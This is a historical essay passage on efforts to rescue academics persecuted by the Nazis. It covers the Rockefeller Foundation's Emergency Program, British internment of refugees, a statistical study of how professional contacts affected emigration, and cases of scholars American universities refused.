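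Leaving France took another three months. In late July Makinsky believed he had secured places for Meyerhof on a ship, but the shipping line canceled the reservation because the money was not there. Meyerhof already had his American visas, but the French would not let him go because the armistice barred German citizens living in France as émigrés from leaving the country. They treated him as a German even though the Nazi state had driven him out as a Jew. The foundation, the university and the State Department all intervened without success.

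Meyerhof then turned to the Unitarian Service Committee, an American relief organization that was willing to smuggle people out. With its help Meyerhof, who was 56, and his wife crossed the Pyrenees into Spain on foot. Spanish border officials detained the couple and threatened to deport them until the American consulate got them released. They sailed from Lisbon on the *Exichorda* on 16 October 1940. Just before the ship left, Meyerhof wrote to thank Makinsky for his "incessant help and interest".

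The programme gave Meyerhof a job, a visa and a berth, but it could not get him over the border. For that he needed people who would break French law, and the foundation's five criteria for choosing scholars had no bearing on whether a scholar could find such people. He could have left Paris without smugglers from 1938 until the defeat of France if he had had an American post.

His son Walter needed his own visa. An archive entry lists a letter on the subject that Makinsky (1940) wrote in Lisbon. It was enclosed with another letter dated 10 November, more than three weeks after the parents had sailed.

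### Marc Bloch

In October 1940 the foundation invited the French historian Marc Bloch to join the programme. In April 1941 he heard that American visas were ready for him, his wife and four of their six children. Visas for the two eldest would follow in June, probably because Section 4(d) did not cover children over 18.

Makinsky began arranging the journey for the first six, but Bloch wrote that he and his wife felt unable to travel without the other two. On 28 April Makinsky said he was "completely out of sympathy" with Bloch, who would never get eight places on the same boat unless he was willing to wait until late autumn.

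Makinsky had reason to be exasperated, because he was competing for every berth and a family that turned one down might not get another. But Bloch had been told that the remaining visas were about two months away, so he could reasonably have thought he was only postponing the trip. He was also deciding whether to leave two of his children in a country that had passed racial laws against them.

Later in 1941 the French government barred men between 18 and 40 from leaving, including Bloch's eldest sons. On 31 July he wrote to Alvin Johnson at the New School that he and his wife could not leave them behind. He added that nobody could tell whether the restriction would last or what would happen to people under the racial laws.

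Bloch joined the French Resistance in 1942, and the Gestapo shot him in June 1944. His decision to stay was fatal, as the Rockefeller Archive Center says, but by the end of July 1941 he could have left only by abandoning his sons or smuggling a family of eight across the mountains.

The two cases also show how much family size mattered. The Meyerhofs needed two berths and could walk over the Pyrenees. The American Academy for Jewish Research, which preferred unmarried candidates, was right that families were harder to bring out.

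### What 89 grants achieved

The foundation had budgeted for one hundred scholars and made 89 grants under the Emergency Program.

| Outcome | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached America and took up a teaching post | 52 | 58 percent |
| Spent part of a travel grant but did not get out of Europe | 6 | 7 percent |
| Foundation cancelled the grant because the scholar could not leave or declined | 31 | 35 percent |
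| Total | 89 | 100 percent |

The 52 included some of the best-known refugees of the war. Philanthropy Daily names the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the economist Ludwig von Mises, who in Vienna in 1933 had shown Beveridge the newspaper list of dismissed professors. It gives the number saved as 49, also from the foundation's own count, which changes the success rate by only three percentage points.

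Of the 37 scholars who never arrived, 31 had not begun the journey or spent any travel money. If all 52 who did arrive drew on travel money, then 58 scholars spent some of it, and 90 percent of them got through.

Nobody has divided the 31 into those who could not leave and those who refused, and Bloch's case suggests this would be difficult. He declined in April and was unable to bring his family out in July. A scholar who turned down an offer because his wife could not get a visa, or because he thought the danger would pass, might be counted in either group.

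The programme made 1.7 grants for every scholar who reached America. At that rate, the foundation could have expected about 58 scholars to arrive if it had used all one hundred places, and it would have needed about 171 offers to bring one hundred.

The foundation could have afforded to make more offers than it had places, because a cancelled grant cost it little. With 150 offers, for example, it could have expected about 88 arrivals and would probably have stayed within its budget for 100 scholars. If the borders had opened unexpectedly and nearly everyone had come, it would have had to fund up to 50 more. This was a real risk because the directors already worried that the programme was drifting into relief work, but the foundation had the money to cover it.

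University posts were a limit as well as money, since each scholar needed a university to promise at least two years of teaching. With 171 offers, about 71 universities would have held a post open for somebody who never came. Some would have lost patience, and some might have taken another refugee instead.

The 58 percent is also an average over a period when conditions changed. New exit rules could stop dozens of people at once, as the armistice did with German émigrés, so a fund could not have counted on 58 arrivals from every hundred offers. It would have done best to make offers early, because once Germany barred Jews from emigrating, an offer to a Jewish scholar still there was almost useless.

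### Britain interns its refugees

In May 1940 the British government, fearing invasion and spies, ordered the mass internment of "enemy aliens", meaning people with German or Austrian nationality. Tribunals had classed most of the refugees as friendly the previous autumn, but the police still arrested about 26,700 people, including hundreds of scholars (Cohen 2021, *Challenging the injustice of wartime internment*). Many of the scholars had been in touch with the SPSL, which then had to get them out of British camps.

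The worst danger came from deportation overseas. On 2 July 1940 a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, which was taking internees to Canada, and more than 800 prisoners and crew died. The Home Office mistakenly wrote to the wife of the pharmacologist Heinz Schild that he was among the dead. The Royal Society's *Detained in Douglas* (2018) recounts that he was alive in a camp on the Isle of Man. The Royal Society, University College London and the SPSL were petitioning for his release.

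Conditions in the camps were poor. At Huyton, near Liverpool, men slept without beds and the older ones had no medicine except aspirin, which they had to buy. Several internees there killed themselves in early July. A 62-year-old chemistry professor who had already been in a German concentration camp killed himself rather than let the British police take him.

### Applying for release

At first the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, considered releases case by case. On 4 July he told the House of Commons that he would give special consideration to an internee if a government department argued that freeing him would help the war effort (Hansard, 1940). In August the government published a White Paper listing categories of internees, and only those who fit one were eligible for release.

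Learned bodies advised the Home Office on individual cases. The physiologist A. V. Hill led the effort. He was secretary of the Royal Society, MP for Cambridge University and a founder of the AAC, and had shared the 1922 Nobel Prize with Meyerhof. The Royal Society assessed scientists' cases and encouraged the British Academy and the university vice-chancellors to set up their own committees. The Royal Society of Medicine formed a committee for doctors, which Weindling describes in *The Royal Society of Medicine Committee for the Release of Aliens*.

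Esther Simpson prepared the SPSL's applications with helpers including Gisela Perutz, who had recently married the molecular biologist Max Perutz, a former internee in Canada. The Home Office let the society apply only for people "displaced from University teaching or research posts", so Simpson had to refer others elsewhere. She directed Richard Flatter, a Shakespeare scholar, to the British Academy. No category suited secondary-school teachers, even when their schools were asking for them back.

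The White Paper also left out refugees whom the tribunals had put in category B, the doubtful cases. These included many scientists in Cambridge, where the judge had reasoned that if he were the German government, he would send spies there disguised as refugee scientists. He had put the scientists' families in category B too.

From late July 1940 Simpson worked with Eleanor Rathbone, an independent MP who had founded the Parliamentary Committee on Refugees. Rathbone could question ministers in the Commons, and Simpson knew the procedure and the scholars. On some days they exchanged several names.

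No official figure exists for how many applications succeeded. On 16 October the government told Parliament, according to Hansard, that it kept no statistics of applications for release. Cohen gives a total for Rathbone's committee, which handled 1,693 applications between July 1940 and September 1941, but none for the SPSL. The general figures for releases show how slowly the system worked:

| Date in 1940 | Internees released | Still interned |
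|---|---|---|
| 17 September | 2,516 | about 17,700 |
| October | about 5,000 | not given |
| December | 8,000 | some 19,000 |

The September row comes from Hansard and the others from The National Archives. The December total is probably higher than September's because it includes people in Canada and Australia. By December about 30 percent of the internees, or 8,000 people, had been released, including 1,273 who had applied to join the Pioneer Corps, an army labour unit.

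Influential friends often did not speed up a scholar's release. The British Academy's tribunal recommended the staff of the Warburg Institute before anyone else, but none of them had been released by 18 September. The art historian Otto Pächt, whom the SPSL had commissioned to list the illuminated manuscripts in the British Museum, was still interned at Huyton on 26 September. In October 1940 a writer in The Spectator described a list of scientists for whom the SPSL had applied repeatedly without success. Notes beside the names showed who wanted them, including a London hospital, Edinburgh University and Imperial Chemicals.

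Simpson found "no rhyme nor reason" in the decisions when she wrote about the philologist Richard Samuel, whom the police had taken to Huyton on 12 May. The SPSL had appealed for him weeks earlier, and he stood to lose his university job if he missed the start of term. A bomb had meanwhile wrecked his home in Cambridge.

Hill gave much the same account in a Commons speech of 3 December 1940, reprinted in his collection *The Ethical Dilemma of Science and Other Writings* (1960). He complained that one application had taken 42 days to reach the Royal Society from the Isle of Man. In August the Royal Society had recommended releasing the Italian engineer Enrico Volterra, but he was still in a camp at the end of October, when a university in Argentina renewed its offer of a chair. He had earlier refused the chair so that he could work in England. He wrote to Hill for advice, and the letter took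 20 days to arrive. Hill wired back: "Hold on. Will get you out or bust."

Doctors seem to have fared better once their committee was running. Weindling reports that by October doctors could be released within ten days of their case being put together. These were probably the quick cases, because the eye surgeon Oskar Fehr, who was 69 and in poor health, had to wait until early 1941.

Hill accepted that widespread internment had been necessary that summer. He objected that it was indiscriminate, because universities and learned societies had known many of the internees for years and nobody had consulted those institutions before the arrests. The government could have checked the references and career details that the SPSL held for each scholar it had registered.

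American friends of one internee Hill knew had arranged an immediate non-quota visa for him and his family, and a post as assistant professor in New York. He turned down the offer because he thought it wrong to run away from England when it was in danger.

Scholars still faced restrictions after their release from internment. Hill described a released scientist who could not own a bicycle or a radio, stay out after half past ten at night, or enter the laboratories and library he needed. A public school kept a biologist's teaching job open while he was interned, but the authorities would not let him return to it after his release. The school had to fill the post, and the SPSL paid for the biologist's upkeep.

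## How many escaped, and how much contacts mattered

About four in five of the Jewish academics whom the Nazi state dismissed from German universities had left the country by 1945. The Emergency Committee in New York gave grants to only about one in eighteen of the people who appealed to it. Both figures are sound, but they mostly describe different people, and neither shows how many scholars escaped because a committee helped them.

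### The fate of 1,327 academics

Becker and colleagues tracked individuals instead of adding up the committees' reports. They tried to find where each of the 1,370 people on their roster was on 1 January of every year, using biographical dictionaries, shipping lists, naturalization records, patents and obituaries. They located 1,327 of them for every date they needed.

Alfred Sklower, a marine biologist dismissed from Königsberg, became chairman of a fishing company in Haifa, qualified there as a doctor in 1944, and later studied fish farming in Northern Rhodesia. The census puts him in the same category, emigrant, as a scholar who got a chair at Cambridge.

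| Share who had emigrated by | Dismissed Jewish academics | All German Jews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1939 | 74 percent | 31 percent |
| 1 January 1945 | 81 percent | 51 percent |

If all 43 people the researchers could not fully trace had stayed in Germany, the academics' rate for 1945 would fall only to 79 percent.

The Nazis murdered about 6 percent of the academics, or some 80 people, directly or indirectly. This broad count includes the bacteriologist Arthur Nicolaier, who killed himself in 1942 when he was about to be deported to Theresienstadt. It also includes 15 people who were still alive in concentration camps at the start of 1945, such as the historian Ernst Perels, who died two days after the German surrender.

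The remaining 13 percent or so had neither emigrated nor fallen victim to the Nazis in this sense. Most of them died in Germany of other causes, such as heart attacks or cancer, although persecution may have hastened some of these deaths. A few lived through the war outside the camps because they had at most two Jewish grandparents, did not practise Judaism and were not married to Jews. People who died in Germany of natural causes are counted as not having emigrated, so the emigration rates slightly understate how many would have got out if they had lived.

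In 1945, 473 of the academics were in the United States, 246 in Britain, 67 in Palestine, 46 in Switzerland and 36 in Turkey. Another 41 were in the Netherlands, France and Belgium, and they count as emigrants even though Germany had occupied all three countries in 1940.

The academics' high emigration rate does not show that the committees worked. Most academics knew a foreign language, they had skills that employers abroad wanted, and they lost their jobs sooner than many other German Jews. An academic dismissed in 1933 or 1934 was about 28 percentage points more likely to have left by January 1935 than a comparable colleague whom the law had temporarily spared. The exemption for war veterans therefore delayed some people's escape, though it also preserved the teaching record that American consuls wanted to see.

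Lower-ranked academics were more likely to leave, even though the Emergency Committee normally refused them. About 91 percent of those below the rank of Privatdozent had left by 1939, compared with 67 percent of those at or above it. Younger people had less to leave behind and could more easily start again in another job, so the high departure rate does not mean that they found academic work.

### Richard Courant

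Richard Courant was a leading mathematician at Göttingen until the new government put him on leave in 1933. He spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He had trouble securing a permanent post, but letters from colleagues asking for his help still came "by the dozens", according to his biographer, Constance Reid.

Becker and colleagues found documents showing that Courant helped eight mathematicians find posts. One was Fritz John, whom Courant recommended "in the strongest possible way" for a temporary place at Cambridge. John lived there on an AAC grant. When the grant was about to run out, which would have left John and his sick wife with almost nothing, Courant helped him get a job at the University of Kentucky, and later brought him to New York.

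The committees used Courant as a referee. In April 1934 Walter Adams of the AAC asked him about Erich Rothe, a mathematician from Breslau, and Courant praised Rothe's research. A Rockefeller Foundation officer in Paris asked him to rate Gábor Szegő, who was teaching in Königsberg. Courant placed him below the very best mathematicians but above several other established ones. He added that he imagined Szegő and his family were isolated and unhappy in Königsberg, which the foundation could not have learned from a publication list.

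Courant also took risks for his colleagues. He wrote about Kurt Friedrichs to everyone he knew who cared about applied mathematics, until Hans Lewy, another of the eight, began to fear that Courant was endangering his own position. Friedrichs and Emil Artin, whom Courant also helped, do not appear in the census because they were not of Jewish origin. The Nazis persecuted them because they had Jewish wives.

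Becker and Mukand (2023), in *Escaping persecution*, concede that Courant may have succeeded because he was world-famous. His letters alone cannot show whether ordinary academics also benefited from having colleagues abroad.

### How the study isolates the effect of contacts

Among the mathematicians in the census, 48 of the 58 who had worked with at least one early émigré had left by 1945, compared with five of the ten who had never worked with one. This comparison may overstate the effect of contacts. A mathematician without such a colleague had probably worked in a small department and might have been less well known abroad, and his obscurity could explain both his lack of contacts and his failure to get out.

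Becker and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They treated two academics as contacts if they had worked in the same subject and city at some point between January 1929 and January 1933. Nobody had yet had a reason to make friends in order to escape.
2. They counted how many of each person's contacts were early émigrés, who had left Germany by 1 January 1935. The average was 11.
3. They allowed for each person's record of employment by city and subject, as well as rank, age, family, languages and earlier work abroad. The differences that remained came from staff turnover. For example, the mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and later emigrated early. Mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before he left therefore had one more émigré contact than those who arrived afterwards.
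4. They used the dates of colleagues' dismissals to remove the bias that was left.

The fourth step was necessary because turnover is not random. Some academics moved around because several universities wanted them. They met more future émigrés, and they would also have found it easier to get a job abroad. To separate the effect of contacts from the effect of being in demand, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that changes how many émigré contacts a person has but does not otherwise affect whether that person leaves.

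Under the Civil Service Law, whether a chemist's colleagues lost their posts in 1933 or two years later depended mostly on whether one of the law's exemptions covered them, not on the chemist. But colleagues dismissed early were much more likely to emigrate early. For every ten more contacts dismissed by the end of 1934, a person had about six more émigré contacts. To estimate how much contacts mattered, the researchers used only the differences in émigré contacts that these dismissals predicted.

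Suppose two historians of the same age and reputation had taught at the same university. One had worked with ten colleagues who were too young to have fought and lost their posts in 1933. The other arrived a little later and worked with ten front-line veterans, who kept their posts until 1935. The first historian would have had about six more émigré contacts, for reasons unrelated to his ability. By the study's main estimate, those extra contacts would have made him about three percentage points more likely to have left by 1939.

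The method would fail if the dismissals affected the historian other than by giving him contacts abroad. Seeing ten colleagues lose their jobs might have frightened him into leaving, even if none of them ever wrote to him. The paper argues that all academics already knew about the law and that newspapers reported new suspensions almost daily. This accounts for what people knew, but it accounts less well for fear, since an empty office next door may be more alarming than a list in a newspaper. A better reply is that people tended to go where their colleagues had gone, whereas fear alone would have sent them to any country that would take them.

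The paper also tested whether its method would find an effect where none existed. It assigned academics to the wrong subjects 1,000 times, for instance turning a physicist into an art historian while keeping his real moves between cities, and recalculated everyone's contacts. None of the 1,000 false networks produced an effect as large as the real one.

### What ten more contacts were worth

Ten more contacts among the early émigrés raised an academic's chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points. With the usual margin of error, the true figure is probably between 2 and 8. The effect on emigration by 1945 was the same size. The estimate compares any two people whose number of contacts differs by ten, although Becker and Mukand's summary describes it as the advantage of people with "ten or more ties".

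Academics who had worked abroad before 1933 were about 6 percentage points more likely to leave, and those born outside Germany about 9 points more likely. Academics in the top tenth of their subject by reputation were 11 or 12 points more likely to leave than those in the bottom half. Having ten émigré contacts therefore made about as much difference as having worked abroad, but less than having a top reputation.

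| Group or type of contact | Effect of ten more contacts on the chance of emigrating by 1939 |
|---|---|
| All academics | 5.0 points |
| Academics still in Germany in January 1935 | 13.7 points |
| Colleagues at the start of 1933 | 9.7 points |
| Colleagues only before 1933 | 5.0 points |
| Natural sciences and medicine | 3.5 points |
| Humanities and social sciences | 14.8 points |
| Early émigrés with the same surname in the same city (probable relatives) | about 4 points |

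Contacts of this kind explain only a small part of the exodus. By 1939, 74 percent of the 983 academics had left. The average academic had 11 such contacts, which at half a point each account for 5 to 6 of those 74 percentage points. This estimate assumes that every contact had the same effect, and it leaves out friends at foreign universities, former students abroad and colleagues from before 1929. Still, at least nine in ten of those who left by 1939 would probably have gone without this kind of help.

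Contacts mattered more for academics who did not leave at once. Fewer than half of those still in Germany in January 1935 had got out four years later, and ten more contacts raised their chance of getting out by almost 14 percentage points. For people already abroad by then, extra contacts made no measurable difference. This is not the paper's main result, because staying until 1935 was partly a choice, and those who stayed may have differed from the others in ways the data do not show.

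#### The pull towards the same country

Émigrés mostly helped their former colleagues reach the countries where they themselves had settled. Ten more contacts in the United States or Britain raised a scholar's chance of going to one of those two countries by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of going anywhere else by 30. Ten more contacts in other countries lowered the chance of going to the United States or Britain by 36 points and raised the chance of going elsewhere by 33.

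These figures suggest that contacts in America and Britain increased total emigration by about 13 points, while contacts elsewhere mostly changed people's destinations. But these estimates are much less certain than the main result. The dates of dismissal predict whether a colleague left but not where he went, so they could not serve as an instrumental variable here. The estimates may therefore partly reflect similarities between colleagues, such as everyone in a department already having English friends.

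Two academics in the same subject who had been colleagues in Germany had a 5 percent chance of working in the same foreign city at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3 percent for two who had not been colleagues.

#### Why the humanities gained more

Contacts mattered about four times as much in the humanities and social sciences as in the natural sciences and medicine. Becker and colleagues attribute this to how easily a foreign university could judge a stranger's work. Libraries everywhere held German science journals, and American doctoral students in the sciences had to read German. Historians and legal scholars mostly wrote books in their own language for readers at home, so a foreign dean relied more on someone who knew the author.

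Other results support this explanation. Ten more contacts were worth about 21 points in subjects where people published long works infrequently, such as history, economics and mathematics, but only 3 in subjects where they published shorter works more often, such as physics and medicine. Contacts made no more difference to young academics than to old ones, or to little-known academics than to well-known ones. Employers could see age and past achievements on a curriculum vitae, but not the quality of unfinished work.

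Contacts also seem to have passed on unfavourable information. They helped academics less if their reputation was good in 1933 but poor in the long run, which suggests that colleagues abroad knew whose work was going out of date. The paper cautions that this evidence is weaker, because academics' later reputations depended partly on what happened to them after 1933.

The results fit Esther Simpson's experience that scientists were the easiest refugees to place. They also mean that a historian from a small department was at a particular disadvantage, because he needed contacts more than a chemist did and usually had fewer. Colleagues who were still working with an academic at the start of 1933 helped him about twice as much as those who had stopped working with him a year or more earlier, although the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

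Relatives helped too, but the average academic had fewer than one early émigré from his city who shared his surname. Other early Jewish emigrants from the same city made no measurable difference to academics. Another study, by Buggle and colleagues, found that such contacts mattered considerably for German Jews in general.

### Why the Emergency Committee helped only one in eighteen

The Emergency Committee's 335 grantees were 5.6 percent of the roughly 6,000 people who appealed to it. This does not contradict the 81 percent figure, which covers a different group of people and uses a different definition of success.

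The committee's 6,000 applicants and the people in the census were different populations. The New York Public Library describes the applicants as "displaced scholars and professional persons from Europe", while the census covers only people of Jewish origin who held academic posts in Germany. Even if all 1,370 of them had applied, at least three-quarters of the applicants would still have been other people, including writers, lawyers, and scholars from other countries.

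The 81 percent figure for academics in Germany shouldn't be applied to those in Poland or France. Academics in Germany had more than eight years between the first dismissals and the ban on Jewish emigration. In Poland and France, persecution began within months of the German invasion, when the war had already closed most routes out.

The census counts anyone who left Germany, whether for a professorship in Chicago or a fishing company in Haifa. The Emergency Committee's successes include only people who received money from the committee itself. The New York Public Library notes that the committee also referred many applicants to other organizations, and these people are not among the 335.

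In 1945, 473 of the academics in the census were in the United States. The committee gave grants to 335 scholars, so at least 138 of the 473 reached America without one. Across all destinations, at least 740 people in the census emigrated without a grant from the committee.

Some applicants were already safe in New York, London or Istanbul and wanted a better post or help with a salary. For them, a refusal meant continued poverty or a lost career, but not a return to Germany.

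#### Did the others perish?

Some accounts treat the committee's refusals as deaths. Horowitz (2020), introducing an interview with the historian Laurel Leff in *Ordinary Courage*, writes that only a fraction of the academic refugees seeking American posts obtained visas and escaped, and adds, "The rest perished." If this were true of the Emergency Committee's applicants, more than 5,600 of them would have died.

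That claim is certainly untrue of the academics dismissed in Germany, of whom the Nazis murdered about 6 percent. The mathematician Issai Schur, whom the committee never supported, reached Palestine. Leff told Inside Higher Ed more cautiously that "many" of the scholars left behind had perished, and she is surely right.

Leff also argues that the success of Einstein and other famous refugees has given people the false impression that the vast majority of scholars escaped. For academics who held posts in Germany, that impression is roughly correct. No comparable census exists for scholars in occupied Europe, whose death rate may have been far higher. Neither the 6 percent nor "the rest" can therefore be applied to the Emergency Committee's 6,000 applicants.

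### Counting the same scholar twice

The organizations' own totals are hard to compare, because each one counts something different.

| Source of the count | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Committee, all grants | 335 | People to whom it granted assistance |
| Emergency Committee, placements | 288 | Scholars for whom it gave placement grants |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 303 | Awards under both programmes, including 37 to scholars who never reached America |
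| AAC and SPSL | about 2,500 | People on whom the London office opened a file, whether or not it helped them |
| American consuls, 1933–1941 | 944 | Non-quota visas for professors from any country |

Malherek gives the figure of 288 without explaining why it is lower than the library's 335. The other 47 were probably the artists, writers and others who held the committee's fellowships. If so, the committee paid 335 people, including 288 scholars it placed at institutions. Using 288 would lower the success rate from 5.6 to 4.8 percent.

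The totals also overlap. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Emergency Committee often paid parts of the same salary, so the same chemist could be among both the 335 and the 303. If the AAC in London also had a file on him and had sent his references to New York, and he held a non-quota visa, four organizations would each count the same man.

The Emergency Committee's 335, the foundation's 303 and the 2,500 London files add up to 3,138, but the number of people could be as low as about 2,500 if everyone with American money also had a London file. The two American funders together supported between 335 and 638 people, depending on how many received money from both. A researcher could settle this by matching the names.

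### What the organizations added

Even a perfect list of names would not show how many scholars the organizations saved, because it would not show what would have happened to each person without help. Many grantees were in demand, and the SPSL's staff admitted that some would have found posts anyway.

Fritz John's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a grant from that of a contact. The AAC gave him money to live on, and Courant found him the job in Kentucky. Without the grant, he might have had to leave Cambridge before any offer came, and he might have had no offer when the money ran out if Courant hadn't helped. The AAC could fairly count him among those it had helped, and the census could also fairly treat him as someone with a useful contact.

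Becker and colleagues' estimate of how much contacts helped includes any help those contacts gave through the committees, for instance when Courant answered a question from Walter Adams. They did not set out to measure what the committees achieved.

The organizations' totals could overstate or understate the difference their grants made. They are too high if a grant went to someone who would have left anyway, or if a university took a funded refugee in place of another refugee it would have hired. They could be too low because people who got out early then helped others. The average early émigré in the census had been a colleague of about 21 other dismissed academics. If each tie raised the other person's chance of leaving by half a percentage point, every nine or ten early émigrés led to one more departure by 1939. So if the AAC's grants had enabled ninety people to leave early who would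 otherwise have stayed, about ten of their colleagues would have followed. The organizations' totals would not count those ten departures as a result of the grants.

This reasoning also has a weakness, because the study compares people with more contacts to people with fewer. If foreign universities had only a fixed number of places for refugees, contacts might have affected who escaped but not how many, since a well-connected academic could have taken a place that would otherwise have gone to somebody with no contacts.

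A researcher could run a better test by tracing both successful and unsuccessful applicants to the Emergency Committee, as Becker and colleagues traced the dismissed. The New York Public Library keeps the two groups' files separately. Comparing survival in the two groups alone would be misleading, because the committee chose people whom universities already wanted. The researcher would need a source of variation close to chance, like the war veterans' exemption. The usual upper age limit of 60 might serve, since applicants aged 59 and 61 differed little except in whether they could get a grant. However, the committee made exceptions, and there may have been too few applicants near the limit to give a clear answer.

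## Applicants whom nobody placed

Laurel Leff's *Well Worth Saving* is about the scholars whom American universities turned away. It follows eight people, none of them famous, whom European universities had dismissed as Jews or "non-Aryans" and who were still in Europe at the end of the 1930s: the zoologist Leonore Brecher, the physicists Hedwig Kohn and Marie Anna Schirmann, the historians Hedwig Hintze and Käthe Spiegel, the jurist Max Fleischmann, the musicologist Mieczyslaw Kolinski, and Michael Gorlin, a specialist in Russian. Only one got both a teaching offer and a non-quota visa, according to The Nation's review.

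Leff deliberately chose obscure people, because histories of the emigration had mostly covered those who arrived. Her eight cases show in detail how refusals came about, but not how common a bad outcome was. About three-quarters of the Jewish academics dismissed in Germany had left by 1939, and Leff was looking for people who were still trapped.

### Whom American universities passed over

Universities turned down many applicants as too young, because these scholars had no international reputation yet and would compete with Americans for the same jobs. Universities also turned down older scholars, even famous ones, because they expected only a few more years of work from them, doubted that they could handle an American classroom and did not want to pay their pensions. Leff gave these reasons in Inside Higher Ed.

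High rank could also hurt an applicant's chances. Margarete Zuelzer had directed a protozoa laboratory in Germany and held the title of privy counsellor. After her dismissal in April 1933, her age, qualifications and former position counted against her abroad, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Margarete Zuelzer*. She went to a zoology congress in Lisbon in 1935, found no post, and returned to Berlin.

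Fewer universities were open to women. Princeton appointed only men, and women's colleges often lacked the laboratories a researcher was used to. Some women had also met discrimination before 1933. Brecher and Schirmann had never received the licence to teach, and American universities then held their junior rank against them. The Nation's reviewer attributes this to their sex. Antisemitism also played a part in Brecher's case, because a group of professors who wanted to keep Jews out of the University of Vienna blocked her licence in 1926.

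Researchers at Northeastern University have profiled 80 women scientists and mathematicians who applied to the Emergency Committee. The committee supported four of them, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Forgotten Women Scientists Who Fled the Holocaust for the United States*. That is 5 percent, close to the 5.6 percent for all applicants. The similarity does not show that the committee treated women equally, because the 6,000 applicants included writers, lawyers and others with little claim under its rules, so trained scientists should have done better than average. Many more of the 80 women reached America or another safe country without a grant. Many women scholars came as domestic servants and applied to the committee after they arrived.

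Universities also did not want communists or fascists. Their objection to communists excluded some of the people whom the Nazi state had dismissed for their politics.

The most common objection, in Leff's account, was that a candidate was "too Jewish". Many departments had an informal limit of one Jew, which they justified by claiming that Jews were clannish and would take over once there were two. Hamilton College told the Emergency Committee that it would consider only "Aryans", and Dartmouth would take somebody of Jewish descent who did not seem too Jewish. Leff told Horowitz that in 1938 the president of Northeastern objected to the smell of Jews. Roth's *As scholars tried to flee the Nazis, U.S. universities closed their doors* quotes the book on Harvard's president, James Conant, who feared "a deluge of medium and good men of the Jewish race".

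These preferences favoured converts and people with one Jewish parent or grandparent. The Nazi definition of "non-Aryan" covered them, so a college could help a victim of the Civil Service Law and still avoid hiring anyone it regarded as a Jew.

The Rockefeller Foundation's officers sometimes applied such tests on a university's behalf. In 1940 Dartmouth's president, Ernest Hopkins, asked the foundation for an economic historian who was not "obviously Jewish". The officers considered Marc Bloch a first-rate scholar but ruled him out as "more obviously Jewish". The Nation tells this story and then reports his execution in 1944, but Dartmouth's condition did not keep him in France. The foundation invited him to join its own programme in October 1940, and the trouble over his elder sons' papers came later.

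Money could make up for some of these disadvantages. Leff described one case on the blog The Page 99 Test (2020). A fragrance company paid the $2,500 salary of a refugee named Polak so that the New School could offer him a post. It also paid tuition for his two older daughters, who were not eligible to come on his visa, so that they could enter as students.

### Where applications failed

An application could fail because a committee declined it, because no university would take the scholar, or because a government blocked a placement that a university had agreed to. The first two reasons often overlapped in New York, where the Emergency Committee refused many scholars because no university had asked for them. It refused others under its own rules on rank and age.

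| Scholar | Where the application failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Rona, Hungarian nuclear chemist | Emergency Committee declined | Had to flee in 1940 |
| Max Schacherl, Viennese neurologist, 1938 | SPSL declined at first | Reached London at his own expense, worked unpaid, returned to Austria in 1946 |
| Leonore Brecher | No host | Murdered in 1942 |
| Margarete Zuelzer | No host | Moved to Amsterdam in October 1939, seven months before the Germans invaded |
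| Victor Egon Fleischmann, Viennese doctor, lawyer and historian | No host | Died in Dachau about the end of 1940 |
| Hedwig Kohn, 1939 | Host agreed, visa failed | Got out in July 1940 after new offers |
| Mieczyslaw Kolinski | Host agreed, visa failed | Survived in hiding in Belgium |
| Polak | Host agreed, visa failed | The family's immigration plan collapsed, largely because of the State Department |
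| Alfred Philippson, geographer | Support arranged, government blocked it | Survived three years in Theresienstadt |

Philippson was 77, so his colleagues did not ask any university to employ him. American geographers raised enough money to move him and his family from Bonn to Switzerland and support them there, but the plan failed because the Swiss finance ministry would not license the deposit in a Swiss bank.

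### Leonore Brecher

Brecher studied pigment in butterflies. In the late 1920s she had worked in a Berlin laboratory with Leslie Dunn, who became a zoologist at Columbia University. In 1930 Dunn invited her to spend part of a fellowship in his laboratory, with the possibility of a permanent job. According to an extract from Leff's book on Literary Hub, the American consul in Hamburg refused her a visitor's visa, apparently because she had suggested she might stay in the United States. She went to Kiel instead.

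In 1933 the University of Kiel dismissed Rudolf Höber and closed the laboratory where she worked. She returned to Vienna on 1 November with nothing to live on. Hans Przibram, who directed the Institute for Experimental Biology, gave her a room there and some administrative work. In December she asked Dunn to help her find a research place in America.

Dunn was sympathetic and unusually well placed to help, as secretary of the fund to which 125 Columbia teachers had given almost $4,000. The fund supported five visiting professors, among them the theologian Paul Tillich and the mathematician Felix Bernstein, but Brecher was not a professor. Her application failed for lack of a host, but finding one might not have been enough. Consuls wanted classroom teachers, so a research place would not have got her a non-quota visa.

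She spent more than four years in Vienna before the Germans arrived, poor but not in obvious danger, and no committee would have thought her case urgent. After the annexation in March 1938 the institute dismissed her with 15 other Jewish employees, half its staff. She then wrote to American universities, as did thousands of others. On 14 September 1942 she boarded a train from Vienna with about 1,000 other Jews. At Maly Trostinec, near Minsk, guards took them straight to open pits in a forest and shot them (Leff, *Europe's Desperate Jewish Academics in the Holocaust*).

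### Hedwig Kohn

Kohn had directed eight doctoral students at Breslau and written more than 200 pages of a leading physics textbook. She had received her licence to teach only in 1930, when she was 43. After her dismissal in 1933 she lived on research contracts and worked in a small back room of the physics institute. The institute's director told her to stay because "this nonsense won't last", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Former Duke physicist survived the Holocaust*. She also did not want to leave her family.

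Kristallnacht changed Hedwig Kohn's mind. Rudolf Ladenburg, a Princeton physicist who had directed her doctoral research, began looking for a post for her in November 1938. With his encouragement, the SPSL and the International Federation of University Women found her one at the University of Aberdeen. Winnewisser writes in *Hedwig Kohn* that news of Kohn's British visa came in mid-August 1939. War broke out before she could leave, and Britain cancelled the visas of all enemy aliens.

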